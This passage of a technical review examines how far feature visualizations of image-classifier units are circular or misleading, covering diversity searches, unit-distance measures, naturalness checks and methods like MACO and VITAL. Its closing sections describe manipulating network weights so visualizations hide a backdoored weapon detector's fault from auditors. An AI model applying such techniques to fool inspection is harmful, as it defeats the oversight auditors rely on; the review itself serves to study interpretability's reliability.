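*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of an image and coarse detail on the other. It gives the same argument for causation that was given for curve detectors, which is that every pixel the search changed "is there because it caused the neuron to activate more strongly".

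That is too strong as a statement about pixels. In the Fourier method, adjusting a single wave changes the whole image, including pixels that contribute nothing. The article also says that other patterns along the boundary probably lie outside the area that affects the unit much. If so, they cannot have appeared because they raise the activation. Colour can also mislead. The visualizations show only greens and magentas on the finely detailed side, perhaps because some of the units feeding into these detectors respond slightly to those colours. But the photographs that activate one of the detectors most include the brushed metal of an MP3 player, so bright colour may raise the activation without being necessary for it.

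The article then uses the diversity term to argue that the units are not polysemantic. All the diverse images kept the contrast between fine and coarse detail. According to the article, signs of other patterns would have appeared if the units were sensitive to them. The study of curve detectors uses the same reasoning to support a weaker claim, that its images are evidence against a unit responding about equally to different kinds of picture.

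A unit's activation might reach 100 for curves and 70 for lettering. The program optimizes two images to maximize the sum of their activations plus $\lambda$ times the distance between them. Two different curves could be 4 apart, and a curve and a piece of lettering 10 apart.

$$\text{two curves: } 200 + 4\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{curve and lettering: } 170 + 10\lambda$$

Lettering scores higher only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5. With any smaller value, both images show curves, and the unit appears to have a single meaning. Even with a larger value, gradient ascent still has to reach the lettering from random noise.

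Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, show that a search can easily miss images that activate a unit almost as strongly as the best one it finds. They modelled a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes at one orientation regardless of their position. The model cell's response stayed above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes. Without a diversity term, four of six searches ended at the same image, so the cell appeared selective for one position. With a suitable weight $\lambda$ on the diversity term, the six images were spread evenly over all the positions, but when $\lambda$ was too large, some of them no longer activated the cell well.

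Cadena and colleagues chose $\lambda$ in real networks by taking the largest value that kept the batch's average activation above 90% of the maximum. Under this rule, a batch can include a pattern that reaches only 70% of the maximum if the batch is large enough. With one image at 70% and the rest at 100%, a batch of two averages 85% and fails, while a batch of six averages 95% and passes. If two of the six images were at 70%, the average would be exactly 90%, which is not above the cutoff.

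Failing to find a pattern in a thorough search is therefore fairly good evidence against a second peak of nearly equal height, but weak evidence against a lower one. Anyone making this argument should report $\lambda$, the batch size and the unit's activation for each image. It also helps to plant a known second pattern in a toy unit and check that the same settings recover it, as Cadena and colleagues did with the stripe positions.

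### Measuring invariance on a unit's own images

Cadena and colleagues also used diverse visualizations to measure how much an image can change while a unit stays almost fully active. They applied the method to VGG-19, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet.

The 90% rule selected for high average activation, which guaranteed that result but not the amount of diversity. In layer conv3_1, the smallest distance between any two images in a batch was 2 to 100 times as large as in batches made without the diversity term. In a network with the same architecture but random weights, the images could diversify much less. This comparison is the kind of control that Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend, and it supports the conclusion that training produced the invariance.

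A second measurement tested whether units tolerate shifts. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues optimized a texture twice as wide as the image patch the unit receives, maximizing the unit's average activation over all possible crops. They divided that average by the unit's activation on the diverse images. A unit that responds to a dark grid stayed highly active for crops from anywhere in its texture, while activation dropped substantially for a unit that requires a circular shape in a particular place.

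Although the search aimed directly at the reported quantity, the measurement is not completely circular, because no search can make a unit respond to every crop if the unit needs a circle in one place. A high ratio proves that the unit tolerates shifts of some texture, and a low one suggests that there is no such texture, assuming the search was good enough. Neither result shows how the unit responds to shifts of other patterns. In the early layers of ResNet-50, a newer classifier trained on the same photographs, hardly any units passed the test.

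For their third measurement, they averaged a unit's six diverse images pixel by pixel in all 15 possible pairs, restored the overall contrast and fed the averages back to the network. The search had optimized the original images to activate the unit, but not their averages. Activation fell for the texture units, while units that detect shapes but tolerate small deformations stayed active.

If the six images are nearly identical, their averages will be too, and this index will be close to 1 even for a unit with no tolerance to local changes. Cadena and colleagues found that the averages strongly activated units in ResNet-50, and inferred that these units had a strong tolerance to local changes. But they also found that ResNet-50's images were less diverse than VGG-19's, which could account for some of the result. The distance between the original images should be reported alongside such an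 index.

Some studies of rotation avoid rotating a unit's own visualization. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) uses input samples instead. It compares one channel's response map for a rotated sample with the rotated maps of all the channels for the original sample, and uses the best match as the score. The samples were not optimized to activate any unit, though choosing the best of many channels will raise the score somewhat by chance.

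*A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) uses optimized images for modelled neurons but compares them by eye. Neurons of the same type had similar patterns at different orientations, which the paper presents as evidence for its assumption of rotational symmetry. Some of that similarity comes from the network's design, which includes rotated versions of each feature. The paper also displays the neurons with the sparsest feature weights, which are the most likely to look like rotated copies because they depend on few features.

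### From images to words and back

Researchers can put a hypothesis suggested by one set of images into words, then check it with another set. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Letting the neural code speak*, using models that predict each neuron's response to an image. The models covered 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area.

For each neuron, Lad and colleagues used a neuron model to screen 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned the photographs and summarized what they had in common. An image generator then drew new pictures from the summary, and Lad and colleagues scored these pictures with the same neuron model.

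The pictures drove 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Randomly chosen photographs did so for about 10% of neurons. Selection guaranteed high responses to the original photographs but not to the new pictures, which could have failed if a summary left out whatever drove the neuron. Lad and colleagues didn't revise the summaries after seeing the scores. The test also produced some failures, as descriptions of what suppresses a neuron pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile but only 56% of V1 neurons.

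Lad and colleagues adjusted every picture to the position, scale and orientation that the neuron prefers, so the 96.1% reflects a fair comparison only if the random photographs had the same adjustment. A picture that drives its own neuron may also drive many others. Scoring each neuron's pictures on all the other neurons would show how specific the descriptions are. As with TRIBE v2, the scores are a model's predictions, and no monkey saw the new pictures.

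*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit's activation to guide the search for its label. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation over the five becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores so far and proposes another concept. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general term, the concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. In one case, the unit's initial label was "pool table", but pictures of "weightlifting" activated it more, and the more general term was "physical exercise".

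This method is activation maximization over words. The winning concept's score is probably too high, because random variation in the generator's output can make five pictures of a concept activate the unit unusually strongly. Using the same pictures to choose the concept and to score it is double dipping. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed this bias by testing the labels on newly generated pictures. They report the probability that a picture of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a control picture does. Their labels averaged 0.95 over six networks and beat three rival methods on every one.

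Even with fresh pictures, the comparison between methods is not neutral, because LINE chooses the label whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and the benchmark scores labels by the same kind of activation. Two of LINE's rivals choose labels by how well they fit a collection of existing images. A second measure, further from what LINE optimizes, is the correlation across a set of images between the unit's activation and a separate vision-language model's rating of how well the label fits. By this measure, LINE came first on four of the six networks but lost to an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, on the two trained to recognize places. The correlations were small throughout, ranging from 0.026 to 0.081 for LINE. A label can thus be an excellent description of pictures that activate a unit and still explain little of how the unit responds across a collection.

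### The distance between two units

If a researcher shows unit A's visualization to unit B, the search has settled A's response but not B's. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, built a measure of similarity on this idea. They generate $n$ images for every unit in a layer and compute the average activation of each unit $j$ on the images made for unit $i$:

$$\mu^i_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_j(s^i_t),$$

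where $s^i_t$ is the $t$-th image made for unit $i$. Two units then give two activation vectors, one for each set of images:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu^i_i,\ \mu^i_j), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu^j_i,\ \mu^j_j).$$

The distance depends on the angle between them:

$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_{ij},\, r_{ji})}{2}}.$$

Suppose A averages 10 on its own images and 4 on B's, while B averages 8 on its own and 6 on A's. The vectors are (10, 6) for A's images and (4, 8) for B's, their cosine is 0.84, and the distance is 0.28. If neither unit responded to the other's images, the vectors would be at right angles and the distance would be 0.71.

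B's response to A's images is less circular because the search never used it. A and B might share no features, in which case B could ignore A's images completely. The 6 and the 4 are real measurements. The 10 and the 8 are high by construction, though, and they still enter the calculation:

| Change to the example | Vector for A's images | Vector for B's images | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 6) | (4, 8) | 0.28 |
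| A stronger search doubles each unit's response to its own images only | (20, 6) | (4, 16) | 0.49 |
| B's weights double | (10, 12) | (4, 16) | 0.22 |
| Both units' activations rise by 10 for every image | (20, 16) | (14, 18) | 0.12 |

None of these changes alters which patterns the units detect, yet the distance ranges from 0.12 to 0.49. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic version is sensitive to shifts like the one in the last row. Their natural-image version avoids this by first standardizing each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a dataset. One could do the same for the synthetic version, but that would require a dataset, which the synthetic version was meant to avoid.

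They also define a layer-wise distance, whose vectors contain the responses of every unit in the layer. In an output layer with 1,000 units, 999 entries in each vector come from units that were not used to make the images. In the pairwise version, half the entries come from the unit whose response the search maximized.

For the natural-image version, Bykov and colleagues split a dataset into blocks and took the image from each block that activated the unit most. They tested both versions on output units, whose classes are known, by comparing the distances between units with distances between the class names. These came from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and Word2Vec, which places words according to how people use them in text. Bykov and colleagues call this alignment with human judgment, but no people rated any images. The table gives the average correlation over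 eight networks for each dataset:

| Distance between units | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Synthetic images, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Natural images, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Natural images, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of activations over the whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The layer-wise synthetic distance did worse than its natural counterpart in all 16 networks, by between 0.02 and 0.22, and slightly worse on average than correlating two units' activations over the dataset. Bykov and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the synthetic version as "on par" with the methods that use data. They also chose the settings for both versions to agree best with the same word distances on one of the 16 networks, so the result for that network is not independent.

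The synthetic and natural distances gave more similar results on a task with a known answer. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then used the distances to pick out the digit units as outliers. The pairwise synthetic distance scored 0.89 and the pairwise natural distance scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This fits the earlier result, because telling digits from photographs is much easier than ranking the similarity of a thousand objects.

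Their best use of the method is to generate hypotheses from the distance. In the classifier ResNet18, they used it to identify unit 154, whose visualizations resembled Chinese characters. They then took ordinary photographs, made copies with random characters added as watermarks, and checked whether the unit's activation distinguished the two sets. The unit scored 0.94 on the same scale. The claim that it detects this kind of watermark therefore rests on photographs that were not optimized using any unit's activation.

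Bladon and Bent also tested their images on other units, by recording how strongly each image drove the other six regions. Their objective subtracted the average response of the rest of the cortex, so it favored selective images. Even so, the image for V3, an early visual area, drove V4 more strongly (0.251) than V3 itself (0.179). The image for V2 drove V1 slightly more strongly than V1's own image did (0.158 against 0.155). A perfect search for V1's response alone would have found an image that drove V1 at least as strongly as V2's image did, but this search also penalized responses elsewhere, and it may have stopped before finding the best image.

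Each image's effect on the other region is more telling. The face image pushed the scene region down to −0.147, and the scene image pushed the face area down to −0.125. The scene region has only 194 of about 20,000 points, so the search could have found a face image with almost the same score without suppressing it.

Testing another unit of the same network with the visualization still leaves one source of dependence, because units in a layer share all the layers before it. If an optimized image relies on an oddity in those earlier layers, several later units may respond to it together, even though no photograph would activate them together.

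### The same image in another network

Fel and colleagues tested visualizations on networks other than the one that generated them, so the two shared no layers. They made 500 visualizations of ImageNet classes with one classifier, gave them to six others, and counted how often each of the six chose the intended class. They repeated this for three source networks and compared two visualization methods, MACO and the older Fourier method.

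| Source network | MACO, range over six classifiers | Fourier method, range over six classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even the Fourier images carried over to some extent. The search had no access to the six classifiers, and nothing forced them to agree, but they are not fully independent. Networks that learn the same classes from similar photographs can acquire the same quirks, and adversarial images made for one network often fool another.

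Ranking visualizations by how strongly they activate their own unit would have favored the worse ones. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the target unit's activation rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from photographs of the class. Removing the random transformations from the Fourier method also raised activation, from 3.22 to 12.4, and made the images less plausible.

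Agreement between networks shows that an image carries evidence for a class that other classifiers can use, which is not what a researcher usually wants to know about a unit. A low transfer score doesn't prove that a visualization misrepresents its unit. If the unit relies on a shortcut peculiar to its own network, an accurate visualization should show the shortcut and may fail on other networks. Fel and colleagues accept that images revealing such features might score lower on their measures. MACO also gives every image the frequency content of an average photograph, which may help any classifier trained on photographs, regardless of what the unit detects.

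### The measurements ranked by circularity

The table lists the measurements from most to least circular. If two measurements changed the same thing, the one whose search optimized more directly for the reported result comes first.

| What changed after the search | Measurement | Settled in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bladon and Bent: optimized image against a photograph | A high response to the optimized image | The photograph's response, and so the ratio |
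| Nothing | Cadena and colleagues: crops of an optimized texture | The search raises the response to every crop | How high the unit allows it to go |
| Nothing | *High-Low Frequency Detectors*: diverse images | High activation for the batch | Whether the images share a pattern |
| The image | Zaigrajew and colleagues: new pictures of the winning label | The label's high score on earlier pictures | Whether new pictures score as well |
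| The image | Cadena and colleagues: averages of two optimized images | High activation for the originals | The activation of the average |
| The image | Lad and colleagues: pictures drawn from a description | Extreme responses to the source photographs | Whether the description keeps what caused them |
| The unit | Bladon and Bent: one region's image tested on the others | A high target response and a low average elsewhere | The response of any single other region |
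| The unit | Bykov and colleagues: distance between units | Each unit's response to its own images | Its response to the other unit's images |
| The model | Fel and colleagues: images classified by six other networks | A high score in the source network | The class that each other network chooses |

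## Checking whether the network treats a visualization like a photograph

A visualization made for the class "cat" can get a high cat score from patterns that no photograph of a cat contains. It would show one way to activate the unit, but not how the network recognizes cats. Geirhos and colleagues proposed checking for this problem by comparing the activations that a visualization produces in every layer with those that photographs of the same class produce. They used class units because the photographs are already labeled by class, while no such labels exist for hidden units.

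### The procedure

For one class unit and one layer, the check has four steps.

1. Show the network visualizations of the unit, photographs of its class and photographs of other classes, and record every activation in the layer.
2. For a pair of images, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of activations. It is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
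3. Average the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a visualization and a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{vis}}$).
4. Rescale the last average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

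Here is a layer of five units with invented activations, using a single pair of each kind:

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | Rank correlation with cat photograph 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Cat photograph 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Airplane photograph | 4 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cat visualization | 20 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 0.3 |

The score is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17. The visualization's activations are far larger than the photographs', but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the order of the activations.

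Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on InceptionV1, using 10 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and 10 visualizations of each, made with the method of Olah and colleagues. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified, and they covered 138 layers and sub-layers. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and computing one correlation there took about a third of a second. They estimated that comparing all 1,000 classes in full would have taken about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample of the pairs, even within the ten classes.

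They also left out the few layers where $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ differed by less than 0.01. Scores for layers just above that cutoff are still sensitive to small errors. If the two differ by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ moves the score by 0.5. This is partly why the published curve is an average over seven neighbouring layers, and why the score of any single layer shouldn't be given much weight.

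### The result and its controls

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, visualizations of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of unrelated things did. The score rose only in the last third. The pattern was the same with Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

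A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are unlike the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ with two other collections of photographs and left $r_{\text{vis}}$ unchanged. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15% accuracy. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity alone explained the failure, $r_{\text{same}}$ should have dropped sharply, making the visualizations look better by comparison. But in both collections, photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than visualizations and photographs did, except in the last few layers.

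This control pairs unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original comparison paired visualizations with ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the two don't quite match. Two NINCO photographs of the same object could both activate the network in an unusual way and still correlate well with each other. Pairing an ImageNet-V2 cat with an original ImageNet cat would have been a closer match, and pairing a painted cat with a photographed one would have been a harder test.

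Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualizations may lie much further from ImageNet than NINCO does. That would explain the failure, but the failure would still matter because the network would be processing a visualization differently from the photographs it is meant to explain.

### Does low similarity in the early layers matter?

Some causes of a low score, such as a difference in layout, don't discredit a visualization. The largest layer's 802,816 activations come from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so the correlation compares images position by position. A visualization tiled with cat ears activates an ear channel all over the image, while a photograph activates it in one or two places. Those places vary between photographs, but photographs tend to share a layout, with one object near the middle and background around it. The activation maps shrink towards the output, and the network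 averages over positions at the end, so layout should matter most in the early layers, where the scores were lowest. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the result comes from layout.

Backgrounds can also distort the comparison. Photographs of dogs often include a lawn, which raises $r_{\text{same}}$ whether or not the dog unit uses grass. A visualization without a lawn therefore scores lower, even though Olah and colleagues wanted feature visualization to leave out things that merely accompany dogs. Görgün and colleagues studied a unit in ResNet50 that detects ears and examined two channels in a preceding block. One was active on the ears and the other on the background, but only the ears were relevant to the unit's activation, according to a method that traces an activation back through the layers. Weighting each activation by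 its relevance before computing the correlation would bring the check closer to what Geirhos and colleagues call a path, the part of the network that leads from the input to the unit.

They accept that a good visualization may differ from a photograph in low-level features, such as odd colours. But they object that the mismatch continues into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to object parts and complex concepts. If a cat visualization doesn't activate those layers the way cat photographs do, it is poor evidence of which parts the network uses to recognize a cat.

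Agreement in the last layers can't make up for this, because the search partly guarantees that agreement. A class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant. Any search that raises the score must therefore push those activations towards the class's weights, and the activations for correctly classified photographs tend to lie in that direction too. Even coloured static that a network classifies as a bell pepper would agree with photographs to some extent in the last layers.

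*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) provides a more extreme example. The researchers made sparse changes to a white canvas until its embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a whole image, was close to that of a target. They then blended the result step by step into a real photograph of the target. Similarity to the target often fell sharply before recovering, which suggests that the sparse image reaches a similar embedding in a different way from the photograph, rather than by being a faint version of it. But a blend of any two pictures looks like a double exposure, so it would help to measure how far similarity also falls when two photographs of the same target are blended.

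The early and middle layers therefore matter if someone points to the whiskers in the picture and claims that the network recognizes cats by their whiskers, but not if the claim is only that a certain combination of late features drives the cat unit.

### How far visualizations exceed natural activations

The check uses ranks, so it also ignores the difference in activation size between visualizations and photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues found that visualizations activated hidden channels of InceptionV1 about ten times as strongly as natural images. Bladon and Bent found a ratio of about four for the face area, but they caution that the high response doesn't mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

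Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search when the activation reached a natural level, but the pictures looked no more natural and showed hardly any meaningful features. Excess activation is therefore not what makes visualizations look strange.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) visualized 100 directions in DINOv3, a recent vision network. They tuned each method so that its pictures produced roughly the same activation as the top four photographs. Human raters gave MACO's pictures 1.92 out of 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared meaning, at an average activation of 16.5. Pictures from Zhou and colleagues' own method, which steers an image generator, scored 2.92 at an activation of 16.2.

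Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply even to a perfect regularizer. The most probable image under a model of natural images can be unlike almost every image the model would produce. For example, suppose an image is pure noise, with each of its 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The most probable image is uniform grey, but almost every image drawn this way is speckled and lies about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ standard deviations from the grey one. Activation maximization searches for a peak, so it tends to return something like the grey image instead of a typical one.

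The size of the gap also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations and photographs produced more similar activations in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples than in an ordinary one.

A linear unit shows why this is plausible. If every pixel value changes by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 150,528 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01, and $\epsilon = 4/255$ (the limit used in training this network), barely visible changes produce a rise of about 24. Ordinary photographs almost never line up with the weights this way, but gradient ascent easily finds patterns that do. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to these patterns, so they produce a smaller rise. This explanation is only approximate for hidden units, because the training constrains the network's final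 answer, not each unit separately.

The robust network's visualizations remain distinguishable from photographs even though the gap is smaller. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell an ordinary network's visualizations from photographs, and it was right 99.19% of the time when tested with the robust network's visualizations instead. They ran the layer-by-layer check only on InceptionV1, so it is unknown whether a robust network would do better.

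Even in an ordinary network, visualizations don't always activate a unit more than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues measured how often synthetic images for 90 hidden units of ResNet50 activated their unit more than one of the 50 photographs that activated it most. A score of 0.5 would mean that neither had the advantage. The older Fourier method scored 0.31 and MACO scored 0.26. Images from both methods also had lower average activations than the photographs.

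The comparison with the top 50 photographs is demanding, but a successful search for the maximum should still find an image that activates the unit more strongly than they do. The visualizations may have fallen short because of the settings. Görgün and colleagues optimized on random crops covering about a quarter of the image, and a pattern that works in a crop may work less well in the whole picture. Whatever the cause, anyone reporting a visualization should report its activation beside those of the top photographs, since a visualization that activates the unit less than they do is not the unit's maximum.

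### What passing the check leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not the cow. A visualization of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, although the cow has nothing to do with the unit's response.

Photographs pass this check by definition, so a "visualization method" that returned a random photograph of the class would score 1 on average, even though we would learn nothing from it about the unit beyond its label. The check can therefore identify bad methods, but it is a poor way to rank good ones.

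It is also unclear what the published result implies for hidden units. Curve detector 3b:379 sits in an early part of InceptionV1 where class visualizations scored near 0. But those visualizations were made by maximizing an output many layers later. Maximizing 3b:379 directly involves only a few layers, and the network might process the resulting image more like a photograph in that early part, or less.

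One could adapt the check to a single unit by replacing the photographs of a class with photographs that strongly activate the unit, and comparing only the layers below it. For a polysemantic unit that responds to both cats and cars, one would first need to sort the photographs into groups. Otherwise, the differences between cats and cars would lower $r_{\text{same}}$ and make the visualization look better than it is. The photographs should also include some that activate the unit moderately, because a visualization might match the strongest examples and still misrepresent the unit's usual behaviour.

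### Methods that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with a new kind of visualization. The search starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and a penalty keeps the activations of one hidden layer, $f_\ell$, near those of the photograph:

$$x^{\star} = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\|.$$

At each step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to $x$ and $x_0$. The researchers scored the results by averaging Pearson correlations over all layers. Ordinary visualizations again scored poorly. The new images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other, and the researchers call them "supernatural".

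An image can score above 1 without being more natural than a photograph if it exaggerates what photographs of a class share and leaves out what varies between them. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern that the whole class shares and an equally large pattern of its own. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, but the shared pattern alone correlates with each photograph at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. If photographs of different classes don't correlate at all, the shared pattern scores $0.71/0.5 \approx 1.4$. A score of 1 therefore isn't really the upper bound that Geirhos and colleagues take it to be.

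Much of the good score comes from starting the search with a photograph, so the check mostly measures how much the search has degraded that image. A large $\lambda$ gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, while $\lambda = 0$ let the image drift towards an ordinary visualization. Staying close to a photograph also doesn't show that the original contained the feature. The researchers could push a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in it. They recommend adding a map of which regions of the original mattered.

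VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches a synthetic image's activations to those of real images instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a class unit, it takes 50 photographs of the class and records the activations of each channel in several layers. For each channel, it sorts each photograph's values by size, averages the sorted lists, and adjusts the synthetic image until its own sorted values match the averages. Sorting discards position, so the image must contain the right amount of each feature, but the features can be anywhere. For a hidden unit, VITAL uses the image patches that most activate the unit and weights every activation by its relevance to the unit.

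The table compares the class images for ResNet50. FID measures the distance between synthetic images and photographs in a late layer of that network, and a lower value means they are closer. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with text.

| Images | ResNet50 picks the intended class | FID | CLIP picks the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | | | 69.1% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
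| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |

VITAL's FID is partly circular, because VITAL searches for images whose activations match those of real photographs in the same network used to compute FID. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is aligned with their objective. Fel and colleagues had the same concern about methods that use a learned model of natural images, and excluded those methods from their comparison because they would inevitably score well.

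The CLIP column is better evidence, since none of the searches used CLIP. DeepInversion, which also matches statistics of real images, has the lowest FID, but CLIP recognizes fewer than a third of its images, which shows why the second network is needed.

The low figures for MACO should be read with caution. In the transfer test by Fel and colleagues, every other classifier recognized at least 82% of the MACO images made from a related network, ResNetV2. Here, ResNet50 recognizes only 29% of the MACO images made from ResNet50 itself. The networks differ, but such a large gap suggests that the settings also differed in some important way.

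None of these measures compares visualizations with photographs layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. VITAL would probably do well on that comparison because it has already matched the activations of each channel in several of the layers, so the test would be partly circular too. It also wouldn't rule out the cow on the grass. Görgün and colleagues report a similar case with the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. VITAL drew the whole mushroom without relevance weights, but with them it concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores, which they take to be what the network uses. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people understand and one that is faithful to the network, and here the picture of the whole mushroom was more natural but less faithful.

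The generator that Zhou and colleagues use brings a similar risk. Their method aims to sample images in proportion to

$$p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the generator's estimate of how likely an image is to occur naturally and $\beta$ sets how much the unit's activation counts. The results look like photographs, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the method may miss unnatural patterns that the network really uses.

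They also show that a realistic picture at the right activation can establish little. In one experiment, they steered the generator towards both the unit and a fixed text prompt. Over four pictures, the prompt score, which measures how well a picture fits the text, rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed completely, while the unit's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

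## What manipulated visualizations show

The layer-by-layer check found that an ordinary network processes visualizations and photographs differently. Experiments with deliberately altered networks show that a unit's visualization can be changed to any chosen image without changing how the unit responds to photographs.

### A new picture for the same behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They altered two ImageNet classifiers to test whether this was possible. In InceptionV1, they changed the visualizations of all the class units, either swapping them between classes or replacing them with arbitrary pictures such as the Mona Lisa. In ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of a hidden layer nearly the same visualization.

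| Photographs | InceptionV1 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | fell from 69.146% to 68.744% | unchanged |
| ImageNet-V2, same prediction as before | 9,952 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| NINCO, same prediction as before | 5,797 of 5,878 | 5,878 of 5,878 |

The drop in InceptionV1's accuracy amounts to about 200 more errors on 50,000 validation photographs. The manipulation also worked on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

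They also prove a general result. Take any two units $f$ and $g$ with bounded activations, and suppose that the images a search passes through are never photographs. Then some network contains a unit $h$ with

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{for images that the search visits} \\ f(x) & \text{for photographs.} \end{cases}$$

The assumption is plausible, since the images along a typical search don't resemble photographs at any step.

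This result is stronger than the earlier theorems, in which an observer knew only a unit's highest and lowest activations. Here the observer can record the activation at every step of the search and still learn nothing about $f$. The proof requires only two non-overlapping sets of images, so the same reasoning applies to rotated or recoloured copies of the visualization.

### Changing only the weights

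Geirhos and colleagues added parts to their networks, which an auditor could notice by comparing the network with the standard design. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues changed only the weights in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024, published at NeurIPS in 2025).

One of their targets was the "wolf spider" class unit of ResNet-50, whose visualization they pushed towards a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. They used CLIP to score how well the visualization matched a description of each. It matched the spider better before the change (0.29 against 0.23) and the Dalmatian better afterwards (0.31 against 0.23). The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly, with a score of 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

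The replacement was only partial. The visualization took on the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the picture. In small networks trained on small images, the copy was nearly exact. The manipulation also reduced accuracy less in larger networks. Across 16 classifiers of different sizes, the loss ranged from about 51 percentage points in the smallest to about 2 in the largest.

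Bareeva and colleagues then staged an audit of a weapon detector they had built to misclassify every assault rifle as "non-weapon". One direction in the network represents assault rifles, and its original visualization shows a rifle. An auditor who saw that picture and found that the direction pushed the detector towards "non-weapon" would have discovered the fault.

After the manipulation, the visualization showed a penguin, but the detector still missed every assault rifle. It caught 98.04% of other weapons, compared with 99.30% before, and the direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly. An auditor relying on the visualization would conclude that penguins make the detector less likely to report a weapon, which seems harmless.

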